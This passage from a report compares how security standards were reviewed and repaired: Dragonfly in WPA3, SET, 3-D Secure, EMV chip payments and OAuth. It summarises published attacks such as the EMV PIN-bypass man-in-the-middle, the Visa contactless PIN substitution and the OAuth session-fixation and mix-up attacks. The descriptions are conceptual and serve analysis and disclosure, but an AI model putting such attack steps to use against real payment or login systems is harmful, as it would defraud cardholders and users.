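René Struik, who had worked on the WEP repair, reviewed a later draft in November 2013. *Review of draft-irtf-dragonfly-02* (Ladd, 2013) reproduces his review with Harkins's replies. Struik warned that several steps could leak information about the password unless implementers were "extremely careful". He added that mixing changing values into the calculation would give an attacker a set of results to exploit. Harkins replied, "Please explain this attack." In WPA3, the changing hardware addresses gave attackers such a set of results.

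| Objection | What Vanhoef and Ronen found | Did it predict a flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the devices' identities out of the password calculation (several reviewers, 2010–2013) | Each new address gave the attacker another test of the password | Yes; following this advice would have prevented most of the attacks |
| The test for a valid point can leak information (Struik, 2013) | Patterns of memory use revealed the result | Yes |
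| Products may run too few rounds (Struik, 2013) | Software for two Wi-Fi radios ran as few as 8 | Yes |
| An attacker can send a device's own messages back to it (Struik, 2013) | This worked on some products | Partly; according to Harkins, 802.11 already covered it |
| Nobody has proved the protocol secure (Jonathan Katz, 2012, and others) | A 2015 proof covered a close variant, but the attacks used timing and memory | No |

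In 2012 CFRG participants also warned of timing leaks at two points in the version of the calculation that doesn't use curves, but only one of the leaks was real. Vanhoef and Ronen think the resulting confusion probably explains why Wi-Fi adopted no defence against either.

Harkins deserves some sympathy, because specialists in password protocols generally didn't consider such attacks in their analyses at the time. Feng Hao, who had reported a flaw in an earlier Dragonfly draft, pointed this out in *Suggestion for open competition on PAKE* (2014).

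WPA3's transition mode, which lets old devices join with WPA2 and the same password, is open to an attack that nobody reviewing Dragonfly in 2013 could have found. An attacker sets up a fake network with the same name as the real one but offers only WPA2. A phone that supports WPA3 tries to join and detects the downgrade partway through, but by then it has sent enough data for the attacker to start guessing passwords offline. Some products avoided this by recording which networks supported WPA3.

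Vanhoef and Ronen still considered WPA3 better than WPA2, and the new drafts of the Wi-Fi protocols included their proposed changes.

### Two venues, two outcomes

The objections had more effect at the IETF than in Wi-Fi. *Question regarding CFRG process* (Perrin, 2013) contains a timeline of the discussion. Kevin Igoe, one of the CFRG's two chairs, told the IETF's TLS working group in July 2012, "We approve of it". The following April he wrote that "no one has raised any issues", although Fluhrer, Katz and others had. When the TLS group's chairs announced in November 2013 that the CFRG had reviewed Dragonfly with satisfactory results, Struik and others disputed this claim. The TLS group stopped work on its Dragonfly extension in December.

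Harkins replied in *Question regarding CFRG process* (2013) that Perrin's account was "extremely misleading". He said that Perrin had misdescribed several messages, that reviewers' comments had led to changes, and that the remaining disagreements were partly about taste. In *Dragonfly has advantages*, Paul Lambert argued that nobody had shown the protocol was broken and that the alternatives weren't viable in the products he built. He had a point at the time, since the critics had described risks but no one had yet exploited them to recover a password from a Wi-Fi product.

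The TLS group's decision didn't apply to Wi-Fi, whose standard had included Dragonfly since 2011. Perrin noted in *Use cases for PAKE?* (March 2014) that the IETF draft had the repeated rounds but the Wi-Fi version didn't. The IEEE later added them. According to the IETF's *Shepherd writeup*, the TLS version reappeared as an independent submission, a route to publication that doesn't require a working group's approval. Ladd, one of its critics, was among the reviewers.

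Vanhoef and Ronen believed that more openness in developing WPA3 and Dragonfly could have prevented most of their attacks. Events after they reported the flaws support this view. The Wi-Fi Alliance privately wrote security advice that wrongly stated one family of curves was safe to use. The researchers found that patched products using those curves still leaked information, and they had to begin a second round of disclosure.

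### Doubts about the reviewers

Igoe worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Requesting removal of CFRG co-chair* (Perrin, 2013) asked for his removal, citing the reports of approval and two suggestions that would have made Dragonfly easy to break. Perrin accepted that these might be honest mistakes, but thought the group needed advisers above suspicion. *Kevin M. Igoe should step down from CFRG Co-chair* (Gillmor, 2013) also asked Igoe to disclose any NSA attempts to interfere with standards.

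The suspicion came from Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator of the random numbers that programs use to make secret keys, which NIST had standardised in 2006. A year later, two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA, which had helped develop the standard, had done this. NIST advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. The affair made it harder to trust expert reviewers, because a deliberate weakness can look like an honest mistake. In 2014 an outside panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly with outside experts, and be able to judge the NSA's advice independently and reject it when necessary.

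Lars Eggert, who chaired the IETF's sister organisation for research, refused to remove Igoe in *Response to the request to remove CFRG co-chair* (2014). He agreed that the group had followed its process imperfectly but didn't think the mistakes justified dismissal. He argued that chairs were "little more than group secretaries" and that public discussion protected the work from anyone trying to subvert it. The IAB (2014), the board that oversees the research groups, concluded that Eggert had handled the request properly.

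Eggert understated a chair's influence. The TLS group had relied on Igoe's spoken report that the CFRG was satisfied, and an ordinary participant's word would hardly have carried as much weight. But Eggert was right that public discussion is a safeguard, because members could check the report against the mailing list and object. Companies with a stake in the outcome also chair FIDO's payments group, but its discussions aren't public.

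## Card payments: SET, 3-D Secure and EMV

Visa and Mastercard, whose employees chair FIDO's payments group, had already produced three large payment standards. SET protected card payments on the internet, but hardly anyone used it. 3-D Secure did part of the same job less well, but spread to hundreds of millions of cardholders. EMV put chips in payment cards, and researchers were still finding serious flaws in it more than twenty years after it was designed. Liability for fraud seems to have affected the spread of these standards more than their security did.

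### SET and the dual signature

Visa and Mastercard published version 1.0 of Secure Electronic Transaction (SET) in 1997. A shop that takes a card number on a web page only needs to know that it will be paid, and the bank doesn't need to know what the customer bought. SET could hide the card number from the shop and the order from the bank while still proving that the two belonged together.

SET relied on certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a certain person or company. The shopper's bank certified her key, the shop's bank certified the shop's key, and the card brands certified the banks. A program on the shopper's computer, called a wallet, stored her secret key.

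Suppose she orders a medical book for $30.

1. Her wallet writes two documents with the same transaction number. The order names the book and the price, and the payment instruction contains her card number and the amount.
2. The wallet calculates a hash of each document, joins the two hashes, hashes the result and signs it. This is the dual signature.
3. The wallet encrypts the payment instruction so that only the payment gateway, which works for the shop's bank, can read it.
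4. The shop receives the order, the hash of the payment instruction, the dual signature and the encrypted instruction. It hashes the order itself, joins the two hashes and checks the signature.
5. The shop forwards the encrypted instruction. The gateway decrypts and hashes it, joins the result to the hash of the order, and checks the same signature.

If O is the order, P is the payment instruction, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings, the wallet signs

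H(H(P) ‖ H(O)).

The shop has the order O and a hash of the payment details, H(P), while the gateway has P and H(O), so each can check the customer's signature without seeing the other's document. If a dishonest shop attaches the payment to a different order, H(O) changes and the signature check fails. AP2 similarly uses separate mandates for the shop and the payment companies.

### Why shops kept to ordinary web pages

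Shops already had a simpler method than SET. Browsers could encrypt the card number on its way to the shop, and the buyer didn't have to install anything. With SET, the buyer had to install a wallet and get a certificate from her bank. The shop needed new software and a bank with a gateway, and its programmers had to work from a specification of nearly a thousand pages.

Few of these people had a good reason to make the effort. US federal law limited a credit-card holder's loss from fraud to $50, so SET offered cardholders little. Banks would have had to issue the certificates and help customers with the wallets, although shops usually bore the loss from fraudulent internet orders. Shops therefore had the most to gain, but they couldn't turn away buyers without wallets. They would have had to run SET alongside their ordinary payment pages, and it would have protected only the few orders that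 used it.

Online fraud became a large problem, which counts against the common view that SET failed because it offered more security than shops needed. Murdoch and Anderson report in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* that British losses on payments made without the card present rose by 118% between 2003 and 2008, to £328.4 million, more than half of all card fraud. SET also had a serious weakness, because a malicious program on the shopper's computer might steal or use her key.

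SET required too much of people who gained too little from it. Better incentives might not have saved it, because installing a wallet was a nuisance regardless of who paid for fraud. The card networks' next attempt removed the wallet and changed who paid for fraud.

### 3-D Secure: weak passwords and a change in liability

Visa introduced 3-D Secure in 2001, and shoppers knew it as Verified by Visa or Mastercard SecureCode. The "3-D" refers to three domains (the bank, the merchant and the payment network). Murdoch and Anderson remark that the designers seem not to have considered the customer.

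In the version of 3-D Secure criticised in 2010, the shop sent the card number to Visa or Mastercard and received the address of a password form, which it displayed inside its own checkout page. If the shopper entered the right password, the shop received a code to pass to its bank. Shops that used the system bore less of the loss from disputed payments.

Murdoch and Anderson found basic faults in this design. The form had no address bar, so shoppers couldn't tell whether their bank or a criminal was asking for their password. When one of them looked up the form's true address and rang his bank, it wrongly told him the site was fraudulent. Many banks had customers choose a password during their first purchase, and some checked their identity with little more than a date of birth. Criminals copied these forms to collect the same details.

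Individual banks made some of the worst decisions. The 3-D Secure specification covered messages between the companies but left each bank to decide how to check its customers. One bank asked customers for their cash card PINs. Another prompted anyone who entered two wrong passwords to choose a new one. 3-D Secure also sent the bank a description of the purchase, which SET had withheld.

Murdoch and Anderson argued that 3-D Secure spread anyway because it suited the companies that had to adopt it. Shops passed liability to banks, and banks could pass it to customers through their terms, as the Royal Bank of Scotland did by making customers "financially responsible for all uses of RBS Secure". By 2010 Verified by Visa had 250 million users, while better-engineered login systems such as OpenID and InfoCard, which offered shops no such agreement on liability, had struggled. The comparison supports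 their argument but doesn't isolate liability as the cause, because 3-D Secure also had the card networks' backing and didn't require shoppers to install new software. Krebs on Security's *Loopholes in Verified by Visa & SecureCode* (2011) agreed that such programs add little real security or just move the risk to someone else.

They proposed that the customer approve each specific payment after seeing the amount and the shop's name, instead of typing a reusable password. Ideally she would do this on a separate device with a display she could trust. They thought such a device would cost a bank about $20, and they wanted regulators to let banks transfer liability to customers only after giving them one.

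EMVCo, the card networks' standards company, published version 2 in 2016. It fixed some of these problems.

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual check on the shopper | A password | A one-time code, a fingerprint or approval in the bank's app |
| When the bank interrupts a purchase | Normally every time | Only if data about the device and the order suggest a risk |
| Where she responds | A form inside the shop's page | The same, or her bank's app |
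| Information sent to the bank | A description of the purchase | Much more, including details of her device |
| Fraud losses after a successful check | Usually move from the shop to her bank | The same |

Since 2019, European law has generally required banks to show online shoppers the amount and the payee, and to tie the shopper's approval to both.

### EMV: the PIN check that nobody authenticated

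EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, is the standard for chip cards. It dates from the mid-1990s and was expensive to adopt because banks had to replace their cards and shops had to replace their terminals. Liability rules encouraged adoption here too. In Britain and elsewhere, the shop bore the loss from a disputed payment if the customer had signed, and the customer bore it if the terminal had accepted a PIN. In the United States, from 2015, losses from counterfeit cards fell on the shop or the card issuer, depending on which had not adopted chips. This gave both a reason to adopt chips without shifting the loss to the cardholder.

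By early 2008 there were more than 730 million EMV cards. Two years later, Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, in *Chip and PIN is Broken*, showed that a thief could pay with a stolen card without knowing its PIN.

In the kind of payment they studied, the terminal sent the PIN to the card, and the card replied whether it was correct. The card later produced a cryptographic code that let the bank check the payment details, but nothing authenticated the reply about the PIN. A device between the card and the terminal could therefore withhold the PIN from the card and send the terminal a false reply that it was correct. The card continued as though the customer would sign.

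| Party | What its data showed | Why it didn't detect the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | The PIN was correct | It couldn't read the card's own record, which was in a format meant for the bank |
| Card | Nobody entered a PIN | The terminal's report listed failed checks, and no check had failed |
| Bank | The card received no PIN | It didn't know which check the terminal had made, so it could assume the terminal had no keypad |

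The attack worked at live terminals with cards from every major British bank. The receipts were printed with "Verified by PIN", and banks used such records to refuse refunds. In one 2009 case, the bank and an official adjudicator both relied on those words. The card's own record would have been better evidence, but banks almost always refused to provide it, according to Murdoch and colleagues, who helped customers ask.

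### How the flaw stayed hidden

The core EMV specification had 707 pages. Another 2,126 pages covered testing, and Visa published 810 pages of its own rules. Banks could choose among hundreds of options. To confirm the flaw, Murdoch and colleagues had to establish fourteen facts. Ten were scattered across the four EMV books and one was in a Visa manual. The specifications didn't settle the other three, so the researchers had to experiment on real equipment.

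A reviewer could therefore read the page on PIN replies and find nothing obviously wrong. She would see the danger only if she also considered the format of the terminal's report, the contents of the card's code and the checks that banks left out. Schneier on Security's *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Against Chip and PIN* (2010) quotes Anderson's complaint that each layer of specifications adds rules but "none take responsibility for listing what back-end checks are needed".

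Outsiders had no chance to review EMV's design before banks began spending money on it. Two researchers who were considering the standard for internet payments still noticed in 1999 that it didn't authenticate the PIN check. Some people who responded to the 2010 paper said the card networks had known of the attack since 2002, which would have given the industry eight years to act on it.

Other respondents said the equipment was too bulky for criminals, that chip cards had reduced fraud on stolen cards, or that the card's own record would protect customers. Issuing banks referred questions to the card networks and trade associations, while some experts blamed the issuing banks. The claim about bulky equipment proved wrong. Criminals in France and Belgium are believed to have taken about €600,000 with a miniature version of the equipment in 2010 and 2011.

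In December 2010 the UK Cards Association wrote to Cambridge University asking it to remove a student's thesis on the attack. The banks considered the thesis a "blueprint", according to iTnews' *Bank lobby warns Cambridge over IT security thesis*. Anderson (2010), in *Responsible disclosure and academic freedom*, replied that the letter contained misconceptions and factual errors. The same month, Light Blue Touchpaper's *A Merry Christmas to all Bankers* reported that the attack no longer worked with a Barclays card at a shop that banked with Barclays. A fix was evidently possible, at least when the same bank served both the cardholder and the shop.

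### Forty configurations in one model

A computer can search more combinations of options than a person could check by hand. In *The EMV Standard*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2020) used Tamarin, a program for formal analysis. Tamarin takes rules for what each party and the attacker can do, then tries to prove each security property or find a sequence of steps that violates it.

Basin and colleagues' model of EMV had separate rules for the card, the terminal and the bank. Earlier models had merged the terminal and the bank, which wrongly let the terminal check codes that only the bank can check. One of those models also failed to reveal the 2010 attack, because every terminal in it asked for a PIN in the same way. Basin and colleagues needed more than six months of full-time work to write their own description and model of EMV. They used logs of over 30 real payments to settle what the text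 left unclear.

The attacker in the model controls everything that passes between the card and the terminal. The researchers tested whether the bank would honour every payment the terminal accepted, and whether the terminal and the bank each agreed with the other parties on the details of each payment, including how the terminal had checked the cardholder.

| Type of payment | Configurations analysed | Able to complete a payment | All properties proved |
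|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inserted | 24 | 19 | 3 |
| Visa contactless | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mastercard contactless | 12 | 9 | 5 |

Several of the failures affected only old cards. The worst failure was in Visa's contactless protocol. The card tells the terminal how to check the customer, but in the common configuration nothing protected that instruction from changes. An attacker could replace a request for a PIN with a message that the customer's phone had already checked her. The researchers did this with their own cards and two Android phones, and paid about $190 in a staffed shop, where the cashier saw what looked like an ordinary phone payment. Mastercard's card code covered the equivalent instruction, so the bank would have declined an altered payment.

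The second attack used small payments that a terminal accepts without contacting the bank. With Visa cards and some old Mastercard cards, the attacker could corrupt the card's code. The terminal couldn't detect this, and the bank would reject the payment only after the attacker had left with the goods. The researchers didn't try this in a shop because it would have been theft.

The researchers proposed that terminals request and check a digital signature from the card on every Visa contactless payment, and send every payment to the bank for approval. They used Tamarin to prove that the properties hold with these changes, which require only new terminal software. Visa's specification already allowed the signature for online payments, but only as an option for special-purpose readers. None of the more than ten live terminals they tested used it.

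A proof for one card brand didn't cover terminals that mistook one brand for another. In *Card Brand Mixup Attack*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo made terminals treat Mastercard cards as Visa cards, which let the earlier Visa attack work on Mastercard cards too. Mastercard fixed the problem on its network in 2021, but Visa appeared not to have done so, according to The Record's *Academics bypass PINs for Mastercard and Maestro contactless payments* (2021). Checking a signature also helps only if a failed check stops the payment. In *Inducing Authentication Failures to Bypass Credit Card PINs*, Basin, Schaller and Toro-Pozo later found that some payments go through even when the check fails.

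In eeNews Europe's *Visa contactless card vulnerability exposed*, Visa responded to the first study by saying that researchers had studied such schemes for nearly ten years without any reports of real fraud, and that criminals had found them impractical. This deserves some weight, since a thief needs the card or has to get a phone very close to it. But people had also called the 2010 attack impractical, and fraud that looks like a normal phone payment is easy to overlook. These replies came from Visa, the banks and their trade association. EMVCo seems not to have replied publicly to either study.

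### EMVCo's work on agent payments

EMVCo belongs to American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. In November 2025 it announced that it was considering how 3-D Secure and its other specifications could support payments by AI agents (EMVCo, 2025). It then set up a task force and released a draft framework on 1 September 2026 (EMVCo, 2026).

The draft proposes "Intent Services", a shared record of what a consumer has authorised, which shops, banks and other payment companies could consult and update. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase can look acceptable on its own, and only a running total, which a signed permission can't keep by itself, shows that the fourth one breaks the limit. A shared record could also show whether an agent had already used a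 single-purchase permission, which AP2 makes optional to check.

The record would also have drawbacks. Banks might learn more from it about people's shopping than they would have from SET, and whoever ran it would hold valuable data. The draft describes "authorised retrieval", so the final rules on who may read what will matter a great deal. EMVCo may also develop ways to identify an agent and to mark a payment as coming from one. Nobody has to adopt any of this yet.

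EMVCo's paying Associates reviewed the draft first, and outsiders then had until 30 September to comment. EMVCo (2024) describes the usual ways to take part in work on a new specification or a major revision.

| Participant | Annual fee | Opportunity to comment |
|---|---|---|
| Associate | $27,500, or $15,000 for merchants and industry groups | Early drafts, with at least two weeks to respond, and technical meetings |
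| Subscriber | $2,750 for a company, $850 for an individual | Some drafts, including the final one |
| Member of the public | None | The final draft, for at least one month |

EMVCo must publish its responses to comments and explain any rejections, though commenters can ask to keep their comments private. This process is much more open than the one that produced EMV. EMVCo's *Collaborating for Seamless and Secure Payments Worldwide* (2023) shows the public review near the end of the process, shortly before a vote by the Board of Advisors, which is made up of Associates that EMVCo has approved. Neither document lists an independent security review as a step.

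The Advisors' vote gives them limited power. A majority of those voting yes or no can reject a specification the first time. EMVCo can then revise it and hold a second vote, in which only a majority of all eligible Advisors can reject it. If 50 of 100 eligible Advisors vote no in the second vote, the specification goes ahead even if nobody votes yes. If 51 vote no, EMVCo's managers can still publish it by unanimous decision, but they must give the Advisors their reasons. The Advisors must keep information about the vote confidential.

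A month may be enough to find a missing check in a short specification, but it would not have been enough for Basin and colleagues to model EMV. In 2010, Murdoch and colleagues asked for the next version of EMV to come with a published threat model and security policy. If EMVCo published both with its first drafts on agent payments, reviewers could spend less of that month working out what the designers meant to prevent and more of it looking for attacks.

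## OAuth 2.0: a flexible standard repaired over a decade

Unlike EMV's designers, the IETF developed OAuth 2.0 in public, on a mailing list that anyone could join for free. Researchers nevertheless found serious design flaws in the standard more than three years after its publication, and the IETF took up to nine more years to publish the fixes. A much smaller group of companies had repaired a serious flaw in OAuth 1.0 in two months.

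### The flaw in OAuth 1.0

A small community of web developers finished OAuth 1.0 in late 2007, outside any standards body. By April 2009 thirty companies offered it, including Google, Yahoo and Netflix. A later IETF draft of the protocol (Hammer-Lahav and Cook, 2009) gives the example of a printing service that needs a user's private photos from another site. The advisory reproduced in CGISecurity's *OAuth Session Fixation Security Flaw Discovered* (2009) describes an attack that would work on this arrangement.

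1. The attacker logs in to his own account at the printing service and asks it to connect to the photo site.
2. The printing service gives him a link to the photo site's approval page. The link contains a token that identifies this request. He saves the link instead of following it.
3. He persuades the victim to click it. She sees a genuine page asking whether an honest printing service may use her photos, and she agrees.
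4. He returns to the printing service and completes the request. His printing account can now fetch her photos.

OAuth 1.0's signatures didn't prevent this, because both companies were honest and every message was genuine. The protocol never checked that the person who approved a request was the one who had started it. This kind of attack, called session fixation, had been publicly known since 2002. Days before the news broke, a developer had proposed signing the return address, a related safeguard (*Guess it's time to wait for OAuth 1.1*, 2009). A reviewer could probably have found the flaw before release.

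The flaw came to light through a new Twitter feature. Eran Hammer-Lahav, a Yahoo employee and OAuth's best-known advocate, realised that it was in the protocol, not only in Twitter's version. *How the OAuth Security Battle Was Won, Open Web Style* (2009) describes the response. Nobody was in charge of OAuth, so he and Chris Messina, another advocate, contacted the thirty companies and asked them to keep the flaw secret for a week. Fifty people joined a mailing list to work on the problem. Engineers from Yahoo and Google checked the fixes that small start-ups planned to use.

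Twitter switched off OAuth without explanation, which infuriated developers who depended on it. On 22 April, Payne (2009) explained in *Twitter's official comment on our disabling of OAuth* that the companies had agreed not to reveal even that a flaw existed. The advisory came out the next day, and almost all the providers had OAuth running again within another day. Hammer-Lahav doubted that the same approach would work a year later, when many more businesses would depend on the providers.

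The permanent repair, OAuth 1.0a, followed in June. The printing service now had to declare its return address in its first signed request, and the photo site added a secret code when it sent the user's browser back there. The attacker never saw the code, so he couldn't complete the request. *Fedora 10 Security Update* (2009) reports that a package that added OAuth to Perl programs did not get the new version until October, nearly six months after the advisory.

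### Why OAuth 2.0 dropped signatures

An application using OAuth 1.0 normally signed every request with a secret. It had to put the request's parameters in a fixed order, encode special characters in exactly one way, join everything into a single string and calculate a signature. The server did the same and compared the signatures. If the application encoded a space as a plus sign, the two didn't match, and the developer often had little idea why.

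OAuth 2.0 replaced this with bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The application attaches the token to each request and relies on the encrypted connection to keep it secret. *OAuth 2.0 WTF*, notes from an Internet Identity Workshop session, gives the reasoning: cryptography is hard to implement, and web developers will do something much less secure if a protocol is too hard.

The drawback is that a thief who copies a bearer token from a server's log can make any request the token allows until it expires. A signed request doesn't reveal the secret, so a thief who copies one can't sign a different request. Hammer-Lahav objected while the standard was still a draft. LinuxSecurity quotes him as calling the new direction "a big mistake" and saying that its supporters understood security but "just gave up".

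The working group also left many decisions to others. OAuth 2.0 had four ways to obtain a token, and an application might or might not have a secret of its own. The specification didn't define the token's format or how applications registered. This was partly because people building consumer websites and people selling software to large companies wanted different things, and options let the group publish without settling every disagreement. The working group conceded in the finished text that the specification would probably lead to many implementations that couldn't work together.

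### Hammer's resignation

Hammer-Lahav, by then known as Eran Hammer, had edited the specification for three years and more than two dozen drafts when he resigned in June 2012 and had his name removed from it. In a July blog post, which Financial Cryptography reproduced, he argued that compromises with enterprise companies had turned OAuth 2.0 from a protocol into a framework. Two developers who follow the same protocol should produce programs that can communicate securely, but a framework gives them parts to choose from, so security depends on their choices. The Register's *OAuth 2.0 standard editor quits, takes name off spec* (2012) quotes him calling OAuth 2.0 "a bad protocol".

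He also complained that OAuth 2.0 had no cryptography of its own and relied entirely on the encrypted connection. Carvalho (2012) forwarded this complaint to a W3C list in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell*.

Hannes Tschofenig, a chair of the working group, replied that Hammer had stepped down because the group disagreed with him about certain design decisions. *Identity Protocol Gut Check*, from the research company Forrester, also disagreed with Hammer, and its analyst reported plenty of client interest in OAuth. Supporters could soon cite near-universal adoption. By 2016, billions of people could use OAuth 2.0 to log in to millions of sites through companies such as Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft.

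In a post quoted by tramp in *OAuth 2.0 Standard Editor Quits, Takes Name Off Spec*, Hammer expected OAuth 2.0 to spread for lack of alternatives and then suffer major security failures within a couple of years, so its adoption doesn't settle the argument. But simplicity probably did help it spread. The workshop notes describe OAuth 1.0 as influential but not widely adopted, and SET had already shown that a secure protocol can fail to gain adoption when it is too burdensome for users.

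### Four attacks from an attempted proof

The IETF published OAuth 2.0 as RFC 6749 in October 2012 and a separate threat model, RFC 6819, in January 2013. RFC 6819 is long and detailed, but like RFC 6749, it assumes that an application knows in advance which servers it will deal with.

Three years later, Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) tried to prove the standard secure in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*. Most earlier researchers had looked for bugs in particular products, and the existing formal models left out much of how the web works. Fett and colleagues modelled browsers with windows, scripts, cookies and redirects, and any number of applications and authorization servers. In their model, all four ways of obtaining a token could run at once, and the attacker could take over any party at any time.

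They wanted to prove three properties. Authorization means that an attacker can't access a user's data, authentication means that an attacker can't log in to an application as that user, and session integrity means that an application never connects a user to an account she didn't choose. The proof attempts failed in four places, and each failure revealed an attack.

| Attack | How it works | What the attacker gains | Proposed fix |
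|---|---|---|---|
| 307 redirect | After login, the authorization server redirects the browser with a code that makes it resend the login form, and a malicious application receives it | The user's password | Require a different redirect code, 303 |
| Mix-up | The application sends an honest server's authorization code to the attacker's server | The user's data or a login as the user | Name the server in its answer |
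| State leak | A page link reveals the "state" value that protects a login from forgery | The user ends up logged in as the attacker | Use the value once and limit what browsers reveal |
| Naïve session integrity | The application infers which server the user chose from the return address, which the attacker can choose | The user ends up logged in as the attacker | Record the user's choice at the start |

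Being logged in as the attacker sounds harmless, but anything the user then saves goes into an account the attacker can read.

The 307 attack shows how leaving choices to developers can be dangerous. The specification allowed any kind of redirect and called the choice "an implementation detail". A reviewer who knew how browsers treat each redirect code could have spotted the problem without a formal model. Signing each request, as Hammer wanted, wouldn't have prevented this attack, because the password leaks before the application has a token.

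Fett and colleagues confirmed the attacks on real software. Two products that implement OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, were vulnerable to the mix-up attack, and one was also vulnerable to the 307 attack. The state leak worked on Facebook's kit for PHP developers, and the session integrity attack worked on nytimes.com. After adding their fixes to the model, they proved that it satisfied all three properties.

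That proof assumes that honest sites run no untrusted third-party scripts and follow the published security advice. Its model also leaves out token expiry and cancellation and gives every application full access to the user's data. The proof therefore can't show that a token for reading a calendar is useless for changing it, or that an assistant loses access when its user withdraws permission.

### From discovery to standard fix

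| Flaw | Specification | Discovery | Standard fix | Publication to discovery | Discovery to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session fixation (OAuth 1.0) | Late 2007 | April 2009 | 1.0a, June 2009 | About 1½ years | 2 months |
| Mix-up | October 2012 | January 2016 | RFC 9207, March 2022 | 3 years 3 months | 6 years 2 months |
| 307 redirect and state leak | October 2012 | January 2016 | RFC 9700, January 2025 | 3 years 3 months | 9 years |

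The dates for the mix-up attack are debatable. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett also credit a 2015 paper on OpenID Connect with discovering this class of attack, which would move the discovery about five months earlier. The working group had a draft containing the issuer check in 2016, so developers didn't have to wait until 2022 to use it. Most of the delay came from turning a known fix into a finished standard.

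The response in 2009 was probably faster for several reasons. Hammer-Lahav could email every known provider of OAuth 1.0, but nobody could have contacted everyone using OAuth 2.0. The session fixation attack needed only a click on a link. In 2016, the mix-up attack was less of a worry than it later became with MCP assistants, because most applications then used a few well-known authorization servers.

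*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), published as RFC 9700, collected the repairs. It requires applications that use more than one authorization server to have a defence against mix-up attacks. MCP's first authorization rules, published two months later, did not include one. RFC 9700 also prohibits applications from asking users for their passwords to other services, which was one of the four original ways to get a token. It advises against another of the four, which delivered the token through the browser.

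Authorization servers must also check that a return address exactly matches one the application registered. Some had let an application register a pattern, such as any address on its own domain. A server that read the wildcard in that pattern as "any characters" could accept an address on an attacker's domain that merely ended with the application's domain name, and then send the user's authorization code to the attacker. Lodderstedt and colleagues report that attackers had exploited such mistakes.

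Hammer also got part of what he wanted. RFC 9700 recommends, but does not require, tokens that work only for a sender who can prove possession of a secret key, so a thief can't use a stolen token without the key. Ordinary bearer tokens remain allowed.

### Old servers under new rules

None of these documents changes a server that is already running. A company that built a login system from the 2012 text can leave it as it is, and its customers may notice nothing until someone attacks it. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the new requirements are incompatible with some existing systems and that following them may break connections. They recommend upgrading "as soon as feasible" but set no deadline. MCP's issuer check is still partly optional because a strict one would also break connections.

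Publishing a threat model didn't guarantee that developers would act on it. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that attackers were still exploiting known weaknesses, most of which the 2013 threat model had already covered. The threat model also had gaps. Besides the session integrity attack, Fett and colleagues found a weakness that nobody seemed to have documented. nytimes.com would accept a state value again in a later login, which left the site vulnerable if a hostile authorization server learned that value. The researchers confirmed their attacks on only four products, too few to show how common such mistakes are. But two of the four, Facebook's kit and nytimes.com, belonged to large organisations that could afford security engineers.

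### OAuth 2.1

OAuth 2.1 is meant to give developers one main document to read instead of several that partly correct each other. It will replace the 2012 specification, RFC 6749, combining it with the later security advice and removing the two ways of obtaining tokens that RFC 9700 bans or discourages.

*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2020) first appeared as a working-group draft in July 2020. It was still a draft more than six years later, when Hardt and colleagues released draft 16 in September 2026. The group aimed to send it to the IETF's steering group in December.

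Some security questions were still open in March 2026. According to the IETF's *OAuth WG Meeting Minutes* (2026), John Bradley wanted to remove a version of PKCE that sends the secret unscrambled. Kaixuan Luo questioned whether the issuer check alone could stop mix-up attacks, and the group heard that developers would need more guidance.

Researchers have also kept finding flaws. Eleven months after RFC 9700 was published, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025) began extending it to cover newly discovered threats. Around the same time, the IETF (*WG Last Call*, 2025) asked for final comments on a separate fix for a vulnerability in several OAuth specifications. The vulnerability came from unsafe rules for naming the intended recipient of the signed statement an application can use to prove its identity.

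MCP has based its authorization rules on OAuth 2.1 since March 2025, although OAuth 2.1 is still an Internet-Draft, which the IETF says to cite only as "work in progress". The draft gave MCP's developers safer rules than the 2012 text, but they have to watch for changes because the IETF can still rewrite those rules.

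## TLS 1.3 and a NIST competition: analysis before adoption

The IETF asked researchers to try to prove TLS 1.3 secure while it was still a draft, whereas researchers did not try to prove all of OAuth 2.0 secure until more than three years after the IETF published it.

TLS (Transport Layer Security) protects the connection between a browser and a website. In an opening step called the handshake, the two sides agree on secret keys and the site proves its identity with a certificate. Both sides then use the keys to encrypt what they send and to detect changes. Netscape released the protocol's ancestor, SSL, in 1995. The IETF took it over, renamed it, and published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008.

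### Release, attack, repair

Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe call the process behind those versions reactive because the working group released a design, researchers broke it, and the group patched it. In a proactive process, researchers try to break the design before its release. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018) sets out their evidence, which includes several repairs that didn't last.

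| Weakness | First response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages helped attackers recover a connection's secret (1998) | Servers had to hide the error | Researchers revived the attack several times, including in 2016 |
| Servers revealed whether a message's padding was correct | TLS 1.1 made response times nearly equal (2006) | The Lucky 13 attack used the remaining difference (2013) |
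| An attacker could add their own traffic to an honest user's connection (2009) | A compulsory extension | The Triple Handshake attack got around it (2014) |
| The BEAST attack on one type of encryption (2011) | Many sites switched to RC4, the cipher that had failed in Wi-Fi | Researchers recovered text encrypted with RC4, and the IETF deprecated it (2015) |

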